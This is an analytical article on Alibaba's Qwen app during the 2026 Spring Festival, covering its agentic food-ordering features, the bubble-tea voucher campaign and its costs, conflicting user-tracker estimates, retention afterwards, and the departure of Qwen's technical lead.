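On 6 February 2026, ten days before the first Qwen3.5 model came out, Alibaba began paying for bubble tea that people ordered through the Qwen app. The people using the offer far outnumbered the developers who were trying the new models. The offer depended on changes that Alibaba had been making to the app since November.

### From Tongyi to an app that places orders

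Alibaba first released the app in October 2023 as Tongyi Qianwen and shortened the name to Tongyi in May 2024, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Renames AI App to Stand Out in China’s Crowded Chatbot Market* (2025). By September 2025 it ranked only tenth among Chinese AI apps. On 17 November, Alibaba relaunched it as Qwen (Qianwen in Chinese) and reduced the home page to a text box and some mini programs. Alibaba reported that the app was among the top three free apps in Apple's Chinese store within a week.

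At first the app mainly answered questions. On 15 January 2026, Alibaba (2026) announced that it had connected the app to five of the group's services: Taobao for shopping, Taobao Instant Commerce for quick deliveries of food and drink, Fliggy for travel, Amap for maps, and Alipay, the payment app of its affiliate Ant Group. Users could order and pay for a meal without leaving the chat, but for other goods the app could only recommend products in selected categories, and users had to go to Taobao to buy them. At the launch event Wu Jia, who ran the consumer business, asked the app for 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain. It placed the order, applied the discounts and paid, and the tea arrived shortly afterwards.

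In February Alibaba added two grocery services, Freshippo and Tmall Supermarket, and the ticket seller Damai to the app, according to Wang (2026), writing for Alibaba's own news site. Shopping on Taobao was still under development, Wu said in a 15 February interview that Deep News' *Qianwen President Wu Jia* reported in English. So during the holiday people used the app mostly for food, drinks, groceries, tickets and travel.

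### One order, from the sentence to the delivery

Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "I want to order a milk tea." Pieced together from that account and the companies' own descriptions, the order goes roughly like this:

1. The model works out from the sentence that the user wants a drink delivered.
2. Taobao Instant Commerce supplies the nearby shops, their menus and their prices. The user's Alipay account supplies the location and delivery address.
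3. The model suggests a few drinks. The user picks one and says how they like it, perhaps with less sugar, and the model turns the reply into the options on the shop's order form.
4. The app applies the best discount available.
5. The user confirms, and Alipay takes the payment inside the conversation.
6. The shop makes the tea, and a rider delivers it.

The model interprets the request, chooses what to show and fills in the order. Shops, riders, discounts and payment come from businesses that Alibaba and Ant had built over years, so a rival with an equally good model but no delivery network could not have offered the same service.

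A set of technical rules called the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol connects the parts. The Paypers' *Alipay rolls out the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol in China* (2026) explains that a merchant can use it to connect to many AI apps without building a separate link to each. The Qwen app was the first to adopt it. Users can either approve each purchase (instant payment) or set conditions in advance, such as a spending limit and preferred shops, and let the AI buy without asking again (delegated authorisation).

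Alibaba describes the Qwen app as requiring explicit confirmation, so if the model gets an order wrong, the user can catch the mistake before paying. Under delegated authorisation, only the preset limits would restrict the mistake's effects.

Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026) says a typical purchase takes two or three turns of conversation, less than half the usual number of steps in an ordinary app. This comparison favors the chatbot, because a turn can require typing a sentence, while a step can be a single tap. Someone who orders the same tea every day may well be faster using an ordinary app. The chatbot has a clearer advantage for people who find menus difficult, or for requests that involve several services.

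### Free tea and an overloaded app

Alibaba announced the promotion on 2 February with a budget of 3 billion yuan, about $430 million. It was the company's largest ever for the Spring Festival, as the Lunar New Year is known in China, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen app launches $420 million Spring Festival campaign* (2026). The money was for free orders across Alibaba's services and for red packets, the digital version of the envelopes of cash people give at New Year.

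The first phase offered a 25-yuan voucher, enough for a milk tea, to anyone who updated the app or invited a new user. More than 300,000 drinks shops, including chains such as Heytea and Luckin, accepted it, according to Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Wu told his interviewer that Alibaba began with a limited release at midnight. It set aside 50,000 vouchers to last until six in the morning, and users claimed them all in eight minutes. He had forecast 1 million orders for the first day, and the campaign drew 15 million.

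The app crashed under the demand, and tea shops fell behind. Caixin's photograph from Zhengzhou that day shows delivery riders lined up outside one shop. On 8 February the app's official account on the social network Weibo asked users to give the chatbot a break. Alibaba temporarily stopped issuing coupons. When Reuters tried to buy something the next day, the chatbot repeatedly refused because too many people were taking part (Reuters' *Qwen hits capacity* (2026)). Users who already had vouchers could spend them until 28 February.

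A second wave began on 14 February. Each user could claim ten more 25-yuan vouchers, which also covered film tickets and entry to attractions, according to Deep News' *Qianwen Extends Free Service by Three Days*. If each of the 130 million people who tried the shopping features had used all ten, the vouchers would have cost over 32 billion yuan, so Alibaba must have expected most of them to go unused.

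Alibaba's running totals show how quickly the rush passed:

| Period | Orders (millions) | Average per day (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | 15 | 15 |
| 7 to 11 February | about 105 | about 21 |
| 12 to 23 February | under 80 | under 7 |

The period in the last row includes the second wave of vouchers and the whole nine-day public holiday, yet people ordered at about a third of the earlier rate. Some of the drop may be because many shops close over the New Year.

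By 23 February users had placed nearly 200 million orders. They bought 55 million milk teas, 35 million fruit teas and 11 million coffees, according to the Hangzhou government, along with more than 3,000 tonnes of eggs. The drinks total just over 100 million cups, and one order can include several, so at most about half of the orders can have included tea or coffee.

Alibaba emphasized the app's rural and older customers. Nearly half of the orders in the first six days came from counties and rural areas, Wang reported, and 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase through the app. Alibaba can see purchases on its own platforms but presumably not on those of its competitors, so some of these people may have shopped online elsewhere before. If each placed one order, they accounted for about 1.3% of the 120 million orders. Huanqiu's *全国政协委员陆铭*, an interview with the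 economist Lu Ming, gives a later count of more than 4 million users over 60 who ordered through the AI during the festival, but doesn't specify how many were new to online shopping.

The growth rates in the announcements are less informative. Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) reports that film ticket bookings in the app rose 372-fold, but Alibaba had only just introduced the feature, so there were hardly any earlier bookings to compare with.

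### What each order cost

Three billion yuan divided by 200 million orders is 15 yuan, or a little over $2, per order. If Alibaba had kept to its budget, this would be a ceiling on the average subsidy, because some of the money went on red packets. But Wu said on 15 February that spending had already gone well beyond the announced amount. (Deep News gives that amount as 30 billion yuan, evidently a mistranslation.)

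Another estimate, based on the value of the vouchers, is that the subsidies would have come to about 5 billion yuan if every order had used one voucher in full. The true voucher figure is probably lower, since some people must have paid for their own orders or bought something cheaper than 25 yuan. Neither estimate includes the cost of advertising the app or of the computing power to run it.

Alibaba's accounts do not show how much the vouchers cost, because they group the consumer business behind the app with Freshippo, the logistics firm Cainiao and several other businesses in a segment called "All others". Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of 21.2 billion yuan for that segment, up from 3.4 billion a year earlier. In its notes on the earnings call, VectorShift (2026) attributes the loss to higher spending on AI models and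 the Qwen app. Even if the vouchers cost 5 billion yuan, they would account for less than a third of the increase in the loss.

The campaign was still large enough to affect the whole group's finances. Alibaba's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, went from an inflow of 3.7 billion yuan to an outflow of 17.3 billion. The company attributed this mainly to quick deliveries, cloud infrastructure and the cost of winning users for the Qwen app. Sales and marketing across the group cost 53.4 billion yuan that quarter, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba’s AI cloud gains ask investors to look past profit decline*.

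### WeChat's restrictions

Caixin reported that WeChat blocked links to the Qwen giveaway, citing its rules against paying people to share content. WeChat is China's most popular messaging app and the obvious place to send friends an invitation. Its owner, Tencent, competes with Alibaba in AI.

Tencent had already applied the same rule to its own chatbot, Yuanbao. A Yuanbao giveaway encouraged users to forward links to everyone they knew, and the links filled family chats and homeowners' groups until some people left. WeChat blocked the links on 4 February, two days before Alibaba's campaign began, according to Longport's *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"*.

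A second restriction is harder to explain by that rule. On 9 February WeChat began warning people who opened a Qwen mini program (a small app that runs inside WeChat) that many users had complained and that the program might involve fraud. Anyone who continued reached a page about fraudulent health courses, according to GMT8 Press' *Thousand Questions Toolbox mini program is restricted by WeChat* (2026). The complaints may have been real, but a productivity tool has no obvious connection with health courses.

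None of this did the campaign much visible harm. Its problem in the first days was too many customers.

### What the rivals paid for

Alibaba's competitors were also giving money away, but for different things:

| App | Reward | What users did | Activity the company announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 25-yuan vouchers, from a budget of 3 billion yuan | Updated the app or invited someone, then bought something through it | Nearly 200 million orders |
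| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Cash, from a budget of 1 billion yuan | Entered lucky draws and forwarded links | 3.6 billion draws |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 100,000 prizes, and cash gifts of up to 8,888 yuan | Joined in on New Year's Eve | 1.9 billion interactions |

Tencent's budget works out to less than 0.3 yuan per draw, about a fiftieth of what Alibaba had budgeted per order. People can easily enter draws repeatedly without any interest in AI, although users also made a billion pictures and other items with Yuanbao.

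ByteDance had the advantage of promoting Doubao on the Spring Festival Gala, the most-watched broadcast in China. Its cloud business was the gala's official AI partner, and Doubao appeared on screen throughout. Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026) reports that Doubao's models processed 63.3 billion tokens in one minute after a host invited viewers to take part. People used Doubao to make more than 50 million themed avatars and send 100 million greetings. The prizes included humanoid robots, drones and electric cars, according to The Information.

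Reports differ on what the 1.9 billion covers. Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026) describes it as queries during the show, while Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026) describes it as the total for 16 February. Doubao reached more people that night, but under either description the figure is not directly comparable with Alibaba's orders, each of which involved choosing a product, paying and having a shop fulfil it.

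Nikkei Asia puts the industry's combined spending on New Year incentives at more than 8 billion yuan. Baidu spent 500 million of that on its chatbot, Ernie. On 14 February China's market regulator summoned seven large platform companies, including JD.com and Meituan, and warned them against excessive competition.

### A new habit or a cheap drink

Wu argued that the campaign was more than another subsidy war. He said that ordering tea might look trivial, but it was the first time AI had taken a real part in what consumers chose and bought. He also called the campaign a large "AI stress test", citing the surge in orders and the pressure of fulfilling them. Alibaba Cloud later wrote that the holiday orders were "fostering new AI-driven consumption habits".

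About a decade earlier, Alibaba and Tencent had also spent heavily on holiday promotions, for their payment apps. George Chen, a technology analyst at the Asia Group, told NPR that the competition helped Chinese e-commerce grow as fast as it did. Lu, the economist, thinks people spend less on services such as restaurants and travel than they might because comparing the options takes so much effort. An assistant that does the comparing could raise spending even without a discount.

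Within days of the launch, a Reuters commentary took the opposite view. Published in the Oman Observer as *China’s AI freebies are a show of fear and greed* (2026), it called one-off subsidies a poor way to build loyalty and pointed out that AI apps had yet to find a way to make money. The second objection is weaker for Alibaba than for most companies, since it can earn money from what users buy. Asia Society saw real value in becoming the first AI app that people open for everyday needs, but warned that the campaigns would amount to "expensive traffic-buying" if users left when the subsidies ended.

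Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery rider who normally used Doubao, tried Qwen for the free tea and told NPR, "After that, I didn't use it again." One rider proves little, but average use was also low. About 130 million people had tried the shopping features by 17 February, which works out at roughly one and a half orders each by the end of the holiday. Most of them are unlikely to have formed a habit by then.

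Wu preferred to count how often people asked the app for something with the words "Qianwen, help me". Caixin reports more than 5 billion such requests by 17 February, nearly 40 per person. That is at least 25 requests for every order, though an order supposedly takes only two or three turns. People may have been asking for other kinds of help. They may also have been repeating requests because the app was overloaded.

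Payment figures give a rough indication of what happened next. AI Pay, Alipay's service for purchases made through AI, handled 120 million transactions in one week in February, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Alipay AI Pay solution hits 120m transactions*. China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026) gives a similar figure for the whole month, which suggests either that there were few transactions in the other weeks or that Ant had not updated its number. Months later the running total was about 300 million, according to finews.asia's *Alipay Pushes Deeper Into AI Commerce With New Payment Infrastructure* (2026), a total Alipay would have passed in less than three weeks at the pace of that one week in February.

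AI Pay also serves other apps and devices, so these totals don't measure exactly how many orders the Qwen app lost. But people bought far less through AI once the free vouchers were gone. Some purchases continued, and daily use of the Qwen app fell less after the holiday than daily use of Doubao or Yuanbao. The campaign seems to have led many people to try ordering once and far fewer to become regular customers.

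### Which model took the orders

Qwen3.5-Plus could not have caused most of the orders, although the Hangzhou government's article credits it with the surge. Alibaba released the model on 16 February, and users had placed more than 120 million of the nearly 200 million orders by 11 February. Wang's article on those first six days says the app ran on "Alibaba's most advanced Qwen3 foundation model", the same wording Alibaba used in January. Neither source specifies which Qwen3 model that was.

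Alibaba may have moved the app to Qwen3.5 during the last week of the holiday. The new model's faster decoding could have helped the app serve more customers after it had been turning some away, although the bottleneck may have been the ordering system or the tea shops rather than the model. Even if Alibaba switched on the day Qwen3.5 was released, the previous generation had already handled at least three fifths of the campaign's orders.

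## What the figure of 203 million monthly users measures

The most widely quoted measure of the holiday campaign's success is the Qwen app's number of monthly active users (MAU), which rose from 31.05 million in January 2026 to 203 million in February. Both figures come from AICPB, a Chinese firm that tracks AI products. *Head of Alibaba's Qwen AI division resigns* (Pan and Chen, 2026), the Reuters report on Lin's departure, cited them and said the app now ranked third in the world, behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and ByteDance's Doubao.

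AICPB published its ranking on 3 March. Yicai (2026) reported that Qwen's growth of 552% was the fastest in the world, but the English version of its report gives the total as 2.03 billion monthly users instead of 203 million. Chinese has a single unit for 100 million, and the translation turned 2.03 of those units into 2.03 billion.

The figure counts everyone who opened the app at least once during the month, so someone who opened it once to claim a free tea counts as much as someone who used it every day. *Monthly App Tracker*, a report from the bank Nomura (Shi and Guo, 2026), puts the number of smartphone users in China that month at 1.28 billion. By AICPB's count, about 16% of them opened Qwen.

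### How outside trackers count users

Alibaba can count the app's users from its own servers. An outside tracker has to estimate them, often from a sample of phones, called a panel, with software that records which apps their owners open. The tracker multiplies the share of the panel that used the app by the number of phones in the country.

If a panel had one million phones and 158,600 of them opened Qwen in February, scaling up to 1.28 billion phones would give an estimate of 203 million users. With a panel that large, chance would rarely put the estimate off by more than a million users. The bigger risk is that the panel differs from the population. If it has too many young people from large cities, it will overstate the use of apps that are more popular with them, and adding more phones of the same kind will not correct the error.

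A steady bias of this sort distorts growth less than totals, because it affects both months. But Alibaba's campaign may have changed who was using the app, since nearly half of the early holiday orders came from counties and rural areas. A panel with too few rural phones would have missed part of the increase.

Trackers also have to decide what to count. One person with two phones may appear as two users, and an app that starts briefly in the background may or may not count as active. Websites need a different method, because a phone panel does not record what people do on their computers. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, from the American venture capital firm a16z, ranks websites by visits, using Similarweb data, and separately ranks mobile apps by MAU, using Sensor Tower data. Adding such figures would count many people twice.

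It is unclear how AICPB makes its estimates. Pan and Chen's report describes the 203 million as users of Qwen's "mobile application", so the figure probably leaves out the website. *China AI Products Web Traffic TOP 20* (toolswithai, 2026) lists 31.6 million visits to the Qwen site in February, down from 34.9 million in January. Even if every February visit came from a different person who never used the app, including the website would have raised AICPB's count by only 16%. The table does not name its data source, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that the surge took place almost entirely on phones.

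### The conflicting figures for January and February

Alibaba published higher figures of its own. In January Internet Info Agency reported that the app had passed 100 million monthly users, and Alibaba Cloud later reported more than 300 million "across all platforms" as of February. A third set of monthly figures comes from the research firm Xsignal, which works with the newspaper Beijing News. The newspaper published them in *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), its review of the first half of the year.

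Other figures count daily active users (DAU). Shi and Guo cite DAU estimates from QuestMobile, another Chinese tracker. Reuters reported AICPB's DAU data on 25 February. Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026) summarises an analysis by Morgan Stanley without naming the tracker behind it.

| Period | Users (millions) | Measure | Counted by | Reported by | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
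| January | 31.05 | MAU | AICPB | Pan and Chen | Mobile app |
| January | 72 | MAU | Xsignal | 杜 and 罗 | Unclear, possibly app and web |
| By 14 January | over 100 | MAU | Alibaba | Internet Info Agency | Consumer users, platforms unclear |
| January | 5.7 | DAU | QuestMobile | Shi and Guo | App |
| Early February | under 10 | DAU | AICPB | Reuters | App |
| 7 February | 73.5 | DAU | Probably QuestMobile | Wallstreetcn | App |
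| 16 February | 30 | DAU | AICPB | Reuters | App |
| 21 February | 22 | DAU | AICPB | Reuters | App |
| February | 38 | DAU | QuestMobile | Shi and Guo | App |
| February | 203 | MAU | AICPB | Pan and Chen | Mobile app |
| February | over 300 | MAU | Alibaba | Alibaba Cloud | "All platforms" |
| February | 322 | MAU | Xsignal | 杜 and 罗 | Unclear, possibly app and web |

Much of the spread in the figures comes from comparing monthly users with daily users. An app can have 203 million users over a month and 38 million on an average day. Only disagreements between figures for the same measure and period need explaining.

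### How much of the gap scope can explain

In February, Alibaba's total was about 97 million higher than AICPB's. Alibaba may have included people who used Qwen on the web or through a desktop program, but they would probably account for no more than about half of the gap. The website had at most 31.6 million visitors, and *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) reports only 18 million users in June for the desktop programs of all Chinese AI products combined.

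The rest may come from other places people use Qwen. Alibaba did not define "all platforms", which could include mini programs, smart glasses, or Qwen features inside its other apps. Quark, the productivity app in the same consumer group, would be large enough to account for the rest by itself. Xsignal lists it separately, with 192 million monthly users in July. Alibaba may also count some people as active whom a tracker would leave out, or AICPB may have underestimated the Qwen app's users.

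The January figures are harder to reconcile. Adding all 34.9 million website visits to AICPB's 31 million app users gives 66 million, well short of the 100 million Alibaba announced halfway through the month. Xsignal's 72 million is close to that sum, which would fit a combined count of app and web users. According to 杜 and 罗, Xsignal's total for Doubao covers both. But the same addition gives only 235 million for February, far below Xsignal's 322 million, so including web users cannot explain the whole difference between the two trackers.

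How fast the app seems to have grown depends heavily on the source. Its monthly users rose 6.5-fold by AICPB's count, 4.5-fold by Xsignal's and about threefold by Alibaba's. These rates differ so much mainly because the starting points do. The estimates of users added are closer, at 172 million for AICPB, about 200 million for Alibaba and 250 million for Xsignal. An increase of at least 170 million in a single month is therefore fairly well supported, while the 552% growth figure depends on AICPB's unusually low count for January.

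The app's position among Chinese rivals is also well supported. QuestMobile put it second to Doubao in March, well ahead of DeepSeek's chatbot. The worldwide ranking comes only from AICPB.

### Why the daily figures disagree

Differences in scope cannot explain the disagreement over daily users, because all the figures appear to cover the app. QuestMobile reports 38 million daily users for February, presumably a monthly average, while AICPB's highest figure for any single day is 30 million. If QuestMobile's figure is an average, the two cannot both be right, because an average cannot exceed the highest daily value.

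Morgan Stanley's peak of 73.5 million on 7 February is even further from AICPB's numbers. It probably comes from QuestMobile, because Morgan Stanley puts Yuanbao at about 7 million daily users in January, and QuestMobile's figures in the Nomura report imply the same number. A February average of 38 million is also plausible for an app that peaked at 73.5 million.

The trackers disagree about the other chatbots too. The table gives daily users in millions, with QuestMobile's January figures worked out from the increases that Shi and Guo report:

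| App | QuestMobile, January | QuestMobile, February | Morgan Stanley, peak | AICPB, early February | AICPB, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 74.5 | 95.8 | 144.5 | about 25 | over 100 |
| Qwen | 5.7 | 38 | 73.5 | under 10 | 30 |
| Yuanbao | 7.0 | 17.2 | 40.5 | 20 | 50 |

AICPB's figures are much lower than the other sources' for Doubao and Qwen but higher for Yuanbao, so no single adjustment would make them agree. Some of the difference for Yuanbao in early February may be real, since Tencent's giveaway began on February 1. AICPB's peak for Yuanbao is also consistent with Tencent's announcement of more than 50 million daily users.

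Estimates of monthly users vary as widely for Doubao as for Qwen. Asia Society put Doubao at about 163 million before the holiday, while Xsignal's figures imply about 330 million in January.

For Qwen, Alibaba's order counts fit the higher daily figures better. Users placed about 21 million orders a day from 7 to 11 February. If no more than 30 million people opened the app on any of those days, there were about seven orders for every ten users, even though the app was overloaded. If 73.5 million did, there were about three. The dates also fit the higher figures better, because orders had fallen to a third of their earlier rate by mid-February, which makes 7 February a more likely peak than New Year's Eve on the 16th. Many people may still have opened the app that night to write greetings or make pictures.

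If AICPB undercounted Qwen's daily users, it may have undercounted the monthly ones as well. The true monthly number would then be higher than 203 million and closer to the totals from Alibaba and Xsignal.

### Days of use per user

Daily and monthly figures together show how often the average user opened the app:

d = A × n / M

- d is the average number of days on which each user opened the app.
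- A is the average DAU.
- n is the number of days in the month.
- M is the MAU.

The formula works because a person who opens the app on five days appears in five daily counts. Adding up the daily counts for the month gives the total days of use across all users, and dividing that total by the number of users gives the average days of use per user.

QuestMobile's DAU and AICPB's MAU imply that the average user opened the app on about 5.2 days in February (38 × 28 / 203), compared with about 5.7 days in January (5.7 × 31 / 31.05). That is only slightly less often, even though the app had more than six times as many users in February.

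That conclusion is shaky because it mixes two trackers that contradict each other on daily use. AICPB's data alone give a lower result. If the app had at most 10 million daily users in the first five days of February and at most 30 million on each of the other 23, the total is at most 740 million days of use, or 3.6 days per user. Combining QuestMobile's daily user figures with Xsignal's higher monthly figure gives 3.3 days. Three to five days per user is about as precise an estimate as the evidence allows.

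For Doubao, QuestMobile's February DAU and its March MAU of 345 million imply that the average monthly user was active on about eight days a month. The two figures cover different months but come from the same tracker. The difference from Qwen is in the expected direction, since most of Qwen's users had only just started using the app.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly people used the app. If a fifth of them opened it on 20 days and the rest on one or two, the average would still be about five. A holiday promotion could easily produce that pattern if most people opened the app only to get a free drink.

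According to Morgan Stanley, the average user spent 6.3 minutes a day in the Qwen app before the campaign and 3 minutes at the lowest point during it. Doubao's average fell much less, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7, and Yuanbao's fell by about 32%. Morgan Stanley took Qwen's drop as a sign that people were using the app for coupons rather than for its AI.

The average could have halved even if earlier users stayed as active as before. Morgan Stanley puts the app at about 17 million daily users before the campaign. At 6.3 minutes each, they would have spent a total of about 107 million minutes a day in it. At the peak, 73.5 million users spending 3 minutes each would have spent about 220 million. If the original users still averaged 6.3 minutes, the 56.5 million newcomers would have averaged about 2 minutes, roughly enough time to order a drink. This assumes that the lowest average came on or near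 the busiest day.

### What Alibaba paid for each user

The campaign had a budget of 3 billion yuan, and AICPB says the app gained 172 million monthly users. That works out to about 17 yuan, or $2.50, per user, which is less than the value of one voucher. The actual cost was probably higher, because Alibaba went over its budget. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 5 billion yuan for the order subsidies gives 29 yuan per user.

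Most of these people were existing Alibaba customers whom the campaign persuaded to try another of the group's apps. Taobao had 983 million monthly users and Alipay 952 million in QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). 杨 reports that Alibaba's products together reached 1.265 billion of China's 1.282 billion mobile internet users in June, with duplicates removed. Existing customers are easier to attract than new ones, but each is worth less to Alibaba unless the app leads them to buy more.

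QuestMobile's daily figures can be compared with what rivals spent. The spending estimates in the table come from Morgan Stanley, except for Alibaba's figure, which is its announced budget.

| App | Spending (billion yuan) | Daily users added in February (millions) | Yuan per added daily user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | about 1.5, prizes only | 21.3 | 70 |
| Qwen | 3 (budget) to 5 | 32.7 | 92 to 153 |
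| Yuanbao | 1 | 10.2 | 98 |
| Ernie | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5,000 |

Doubao's true cost was much higher than its figure, which leaves out the cash gifts and whatever ByteDance paid for its place in the Spring Festival Gala. Baidu's campaign for Ernie ran from 26 January to 12 March, so Baidu spent some of the money outside February. Qwen and Yuanbao are easier to compare. If Alibaba had kept to its budget, it would have paid about the same as Tencent for each extra daily user, even though Tencent gave away cash and Alibaba gave away tea. On the higher estimate, it paid over 50% more. The value of that spending depends on how many of those people kept using the app.

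### Whether users stayed after the holiday

AICPB's first assessment was favourable. Qwen had 22 million daily users on 21 February, down 27% from its peak, the smallest drop among the three chatbots in the survey. AICPB attributed the smaller decline to the app's focus on "practical, everyday use cases".

On 21 February it was too early to tell whether Qwen's gains would last, because the public holiday had not ended and people could still use the vouchers. Alibaba extended the vouchers several times, finally to 3 March. Morgan Stanley wrote that the extensions might explain part of Qwen's apparent strength. It found clearer evidence of lasting gains at Doubao, whose daily use settled above its earlier level without a similar extension. Yuanbao's daily use fell back to about where it had started.

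March is a better test because the vouchers covered only its first three days. QuestMobile counted 166 million monthly users for Qwen that month, according to 每日新闻摘录's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026). That is 18% below AICPB's 203 million for February, but the two trackers may differ by that much even for the same month.

Xsignal's figures are more useful because they cover both months. By Xsignal's count, the app fell from 322 million users in February to between 170 and 190 million in the spring, a loss of 41% to 47%. That was still 98 to 118 million more than in January, so the app had a net gain of roughly two fifths to just under half of the 250 million users it had added by February. Some of the February users may have left and others joined later, so these may not all be the same people.

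Dividing the 3 billion yuan by the 98 to 118 million users who remained gives a cost of 25 to 31 yuan per user, or 42 to 51 yuan with the higher spending estimate. This calculation still attributes every new user to the campaign, but the app had been growing quickly before February, so some of them would have come without a voucher.

### Monthly users from March to September

The table shows the later counts in millions, grouped by tracker because different trackers' totals are not comparable. QuestMobile's May figures come from TechNode (2026), and its September figures from 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026). Xsignal's figures come from two Beijing News reports, *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) for July and *AI应用月报* (杜, 罗 and 任, 2026) for August. The June figure for Qwen and the August figure for DeepSeek are calculated from the percentage changes in those reports.

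| Tracker | Month | Qwen | Doubao | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestMobile | March | 166 | 345 | 127 |
| QuestMobile | May | 167 | 382 | 130 |
| QuestMobile | September | 158 | 419 | 123 |
| Xsignal | June | about 207 | 528 | 165 |
| Xsignal | July | 177 | 529 | 139 |
| Xsignal | August | 175 | 553 | about 142 |

The figures in the May row may be for June. TechNode dates QuestMobile's total of 499 million users for all AI apps of this kind to May, while 杨 gives the same total and growth rate for June. The difference hardly matters for Qwen, because its numbers barely changed in the spring.

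Some reports put Qwen's monthly users in May at 234 million, but it is unclear where that number came from. It is 40% higher than QuestMobile's figure and well above the 170 to 190 million that Xsignal counted in the months after the campaign. It would also mean that the app kept growing after the vouchers ended, which neither tracker found.

Both trackers show that the app kept a large audience but stopped growing. QuestMobile's count fell by about 5% between May and September. Xsignal's rose above 200 million in June and then dropped by 16% in two months, to 54% of its February level. Yuanbao was then at about 52% of its own February level, so Qwen had done hardly any better on this measure. Doubao kept adding users over the same period, so by QuestMobile's count Qwen fell from 48% of Doubao's size in March to 38% in September.

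Qwen still had about 50 times as many monthly users in September, at 158 million, as its predecessor, the Tongyi app, had a year earlier. Tongyi had 3.06 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to DoNews' *月活从306万到1.58亿*, a column published in November for the app's first anniversary. But the column also lists weaknesses, including difficulty keeping users after the subsidies, the gap with Doubao, and an immature ability to carry out tasks.

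Newer products with similar names make the recent figures easy to misread. Alibaba began a public test of Qwen Office, a separate assistant for work, in August. 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) reported that Qwen Office had 46.7 million monthly users across all platforms in October. QuestMobile's September figure was 7.9 million. The product may have grown that quickly, but the October figure may also cover more platforms. Xsignal separately tracks a small app with the English name Qwen, which fell from 10.3 million users in June to 8.7 million in July. The Beijing News headline that Qwen had dropped out of the ten-million group refers to that app, not the main one, which Chinese reports call Qianwen.

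### How often people used the app in September

QuestMobile's data show a wider gap between Qwen and its rivals in how often people open the apps than in monthly users. In September the average Doubao user opened the app 72.0 times and the average DeepSeek user 65.9 times, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). Yuanbao averaged 38.7, Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi 26.2, and Qwen fewer than 20.

Multiplying these averages by the monthly users gives a rough total of how many times each app was opened. Doubao's users opened it about 30 billion times that month and DeepSeek's about 8 billion. Qwen had 28% more users than DeepSeek, but they opened it at most 3.2 billion times, less than half DeepSeek's total.

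Alibaba wants people to shop with Qwen, so infrequent use is not necessarily a failure. Someone who orders dinner twice a week and books one train ticket a month may be worth more to the company than someone who asks a chatbot questions all day. But Wu Jia had wanted Qwen to be the place where people start whatever they need to do, and people would normally use an app like that more often than this.

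## Lin's resignation and its connection to the launches and the app

Lin gave no reason when he announced he was leaving. Chinese reporters with sources inside Alibaba mostly linked his decision to a plan to divide his team. The Qwen3.5 launches and the Qwen app's growth may have worsened disagreements about the team's purpose, but no one reported that either made him resign.

### The dates in Beijing and abroad

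The Qwen team announced the Small series on X on the evening of Monday 2 March, Beijing time, according to Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English version of a 36Kr report. Lin submitted his resignation the following afternoon. At 00:11 on Wednesday 4 March he wrote on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen."

At that moment it was still Tuesday in Europe and America, 16:11 in London and 08:11 in California. This explains why reports differ on how soon he left after the release. Pan and Chen counted two days, which is correct for the announcement by Beijing dates. Lahiri (2026) noted in *Alibaba Shock* that TechCrunch counted one. That is correct for the resignation itself, or for the announcement by American dates. The post on X came a little over 24 hours after the models were released.

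Tongyi Lab held its emergency staff meeting at about 13:00 on 4 March. An hour later Lin told his colleagues on WeChat to carry on as planned, without saying whether he would come back. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, approved the resignation on 5 March, and Caixin gives 7 March as Lin's last day.

### The colleagues who left

Bowen Yu, who headed post-training, resigned on 4 March, according to Caixin. *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026) gives 2 March, which would put Yu's exit before Lin's, but most reports say the two left together. Kaixin Li, a core contributor to Qwen3.5 and to the team's vision and coding models, also said goodbye publicly on 4 March. 36Kr reported that several younger researchers resigned the same day.

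Binyuan Hui, who led the coding models, is often listed among those who followed Lin out, as in The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*. Caixin dates his departure to January, when he joined Meta. The confusion probably comes from Hui's 4 March post, "bye qwen, me too", which Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Qwen Core Team Resigns*, took as announcing his departure. If he left in January, he was not reacting to Lin's resignation or to anything that happened in February.

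Lin took over the coding team after Hui left, and he was still advertising jobs on it in the last week of February, so his decision to leave may have been sudden.

### The plan to split up the model team

The best-supported explanation for Lin's resignation is a reorganisation of Tongyi Lab that would have given him a smaller job. Lin's team handled every stage of training for several kinds of model. According to LatePost, as translated by Geopolitechs, the lab planned to replace this arrangement with separate groups for pre-training, post-training, text and multimodal work. 36Kr added that these groups would merge with the lab's other teams, including the image and video team, Wan, and the speech team, Bailing.

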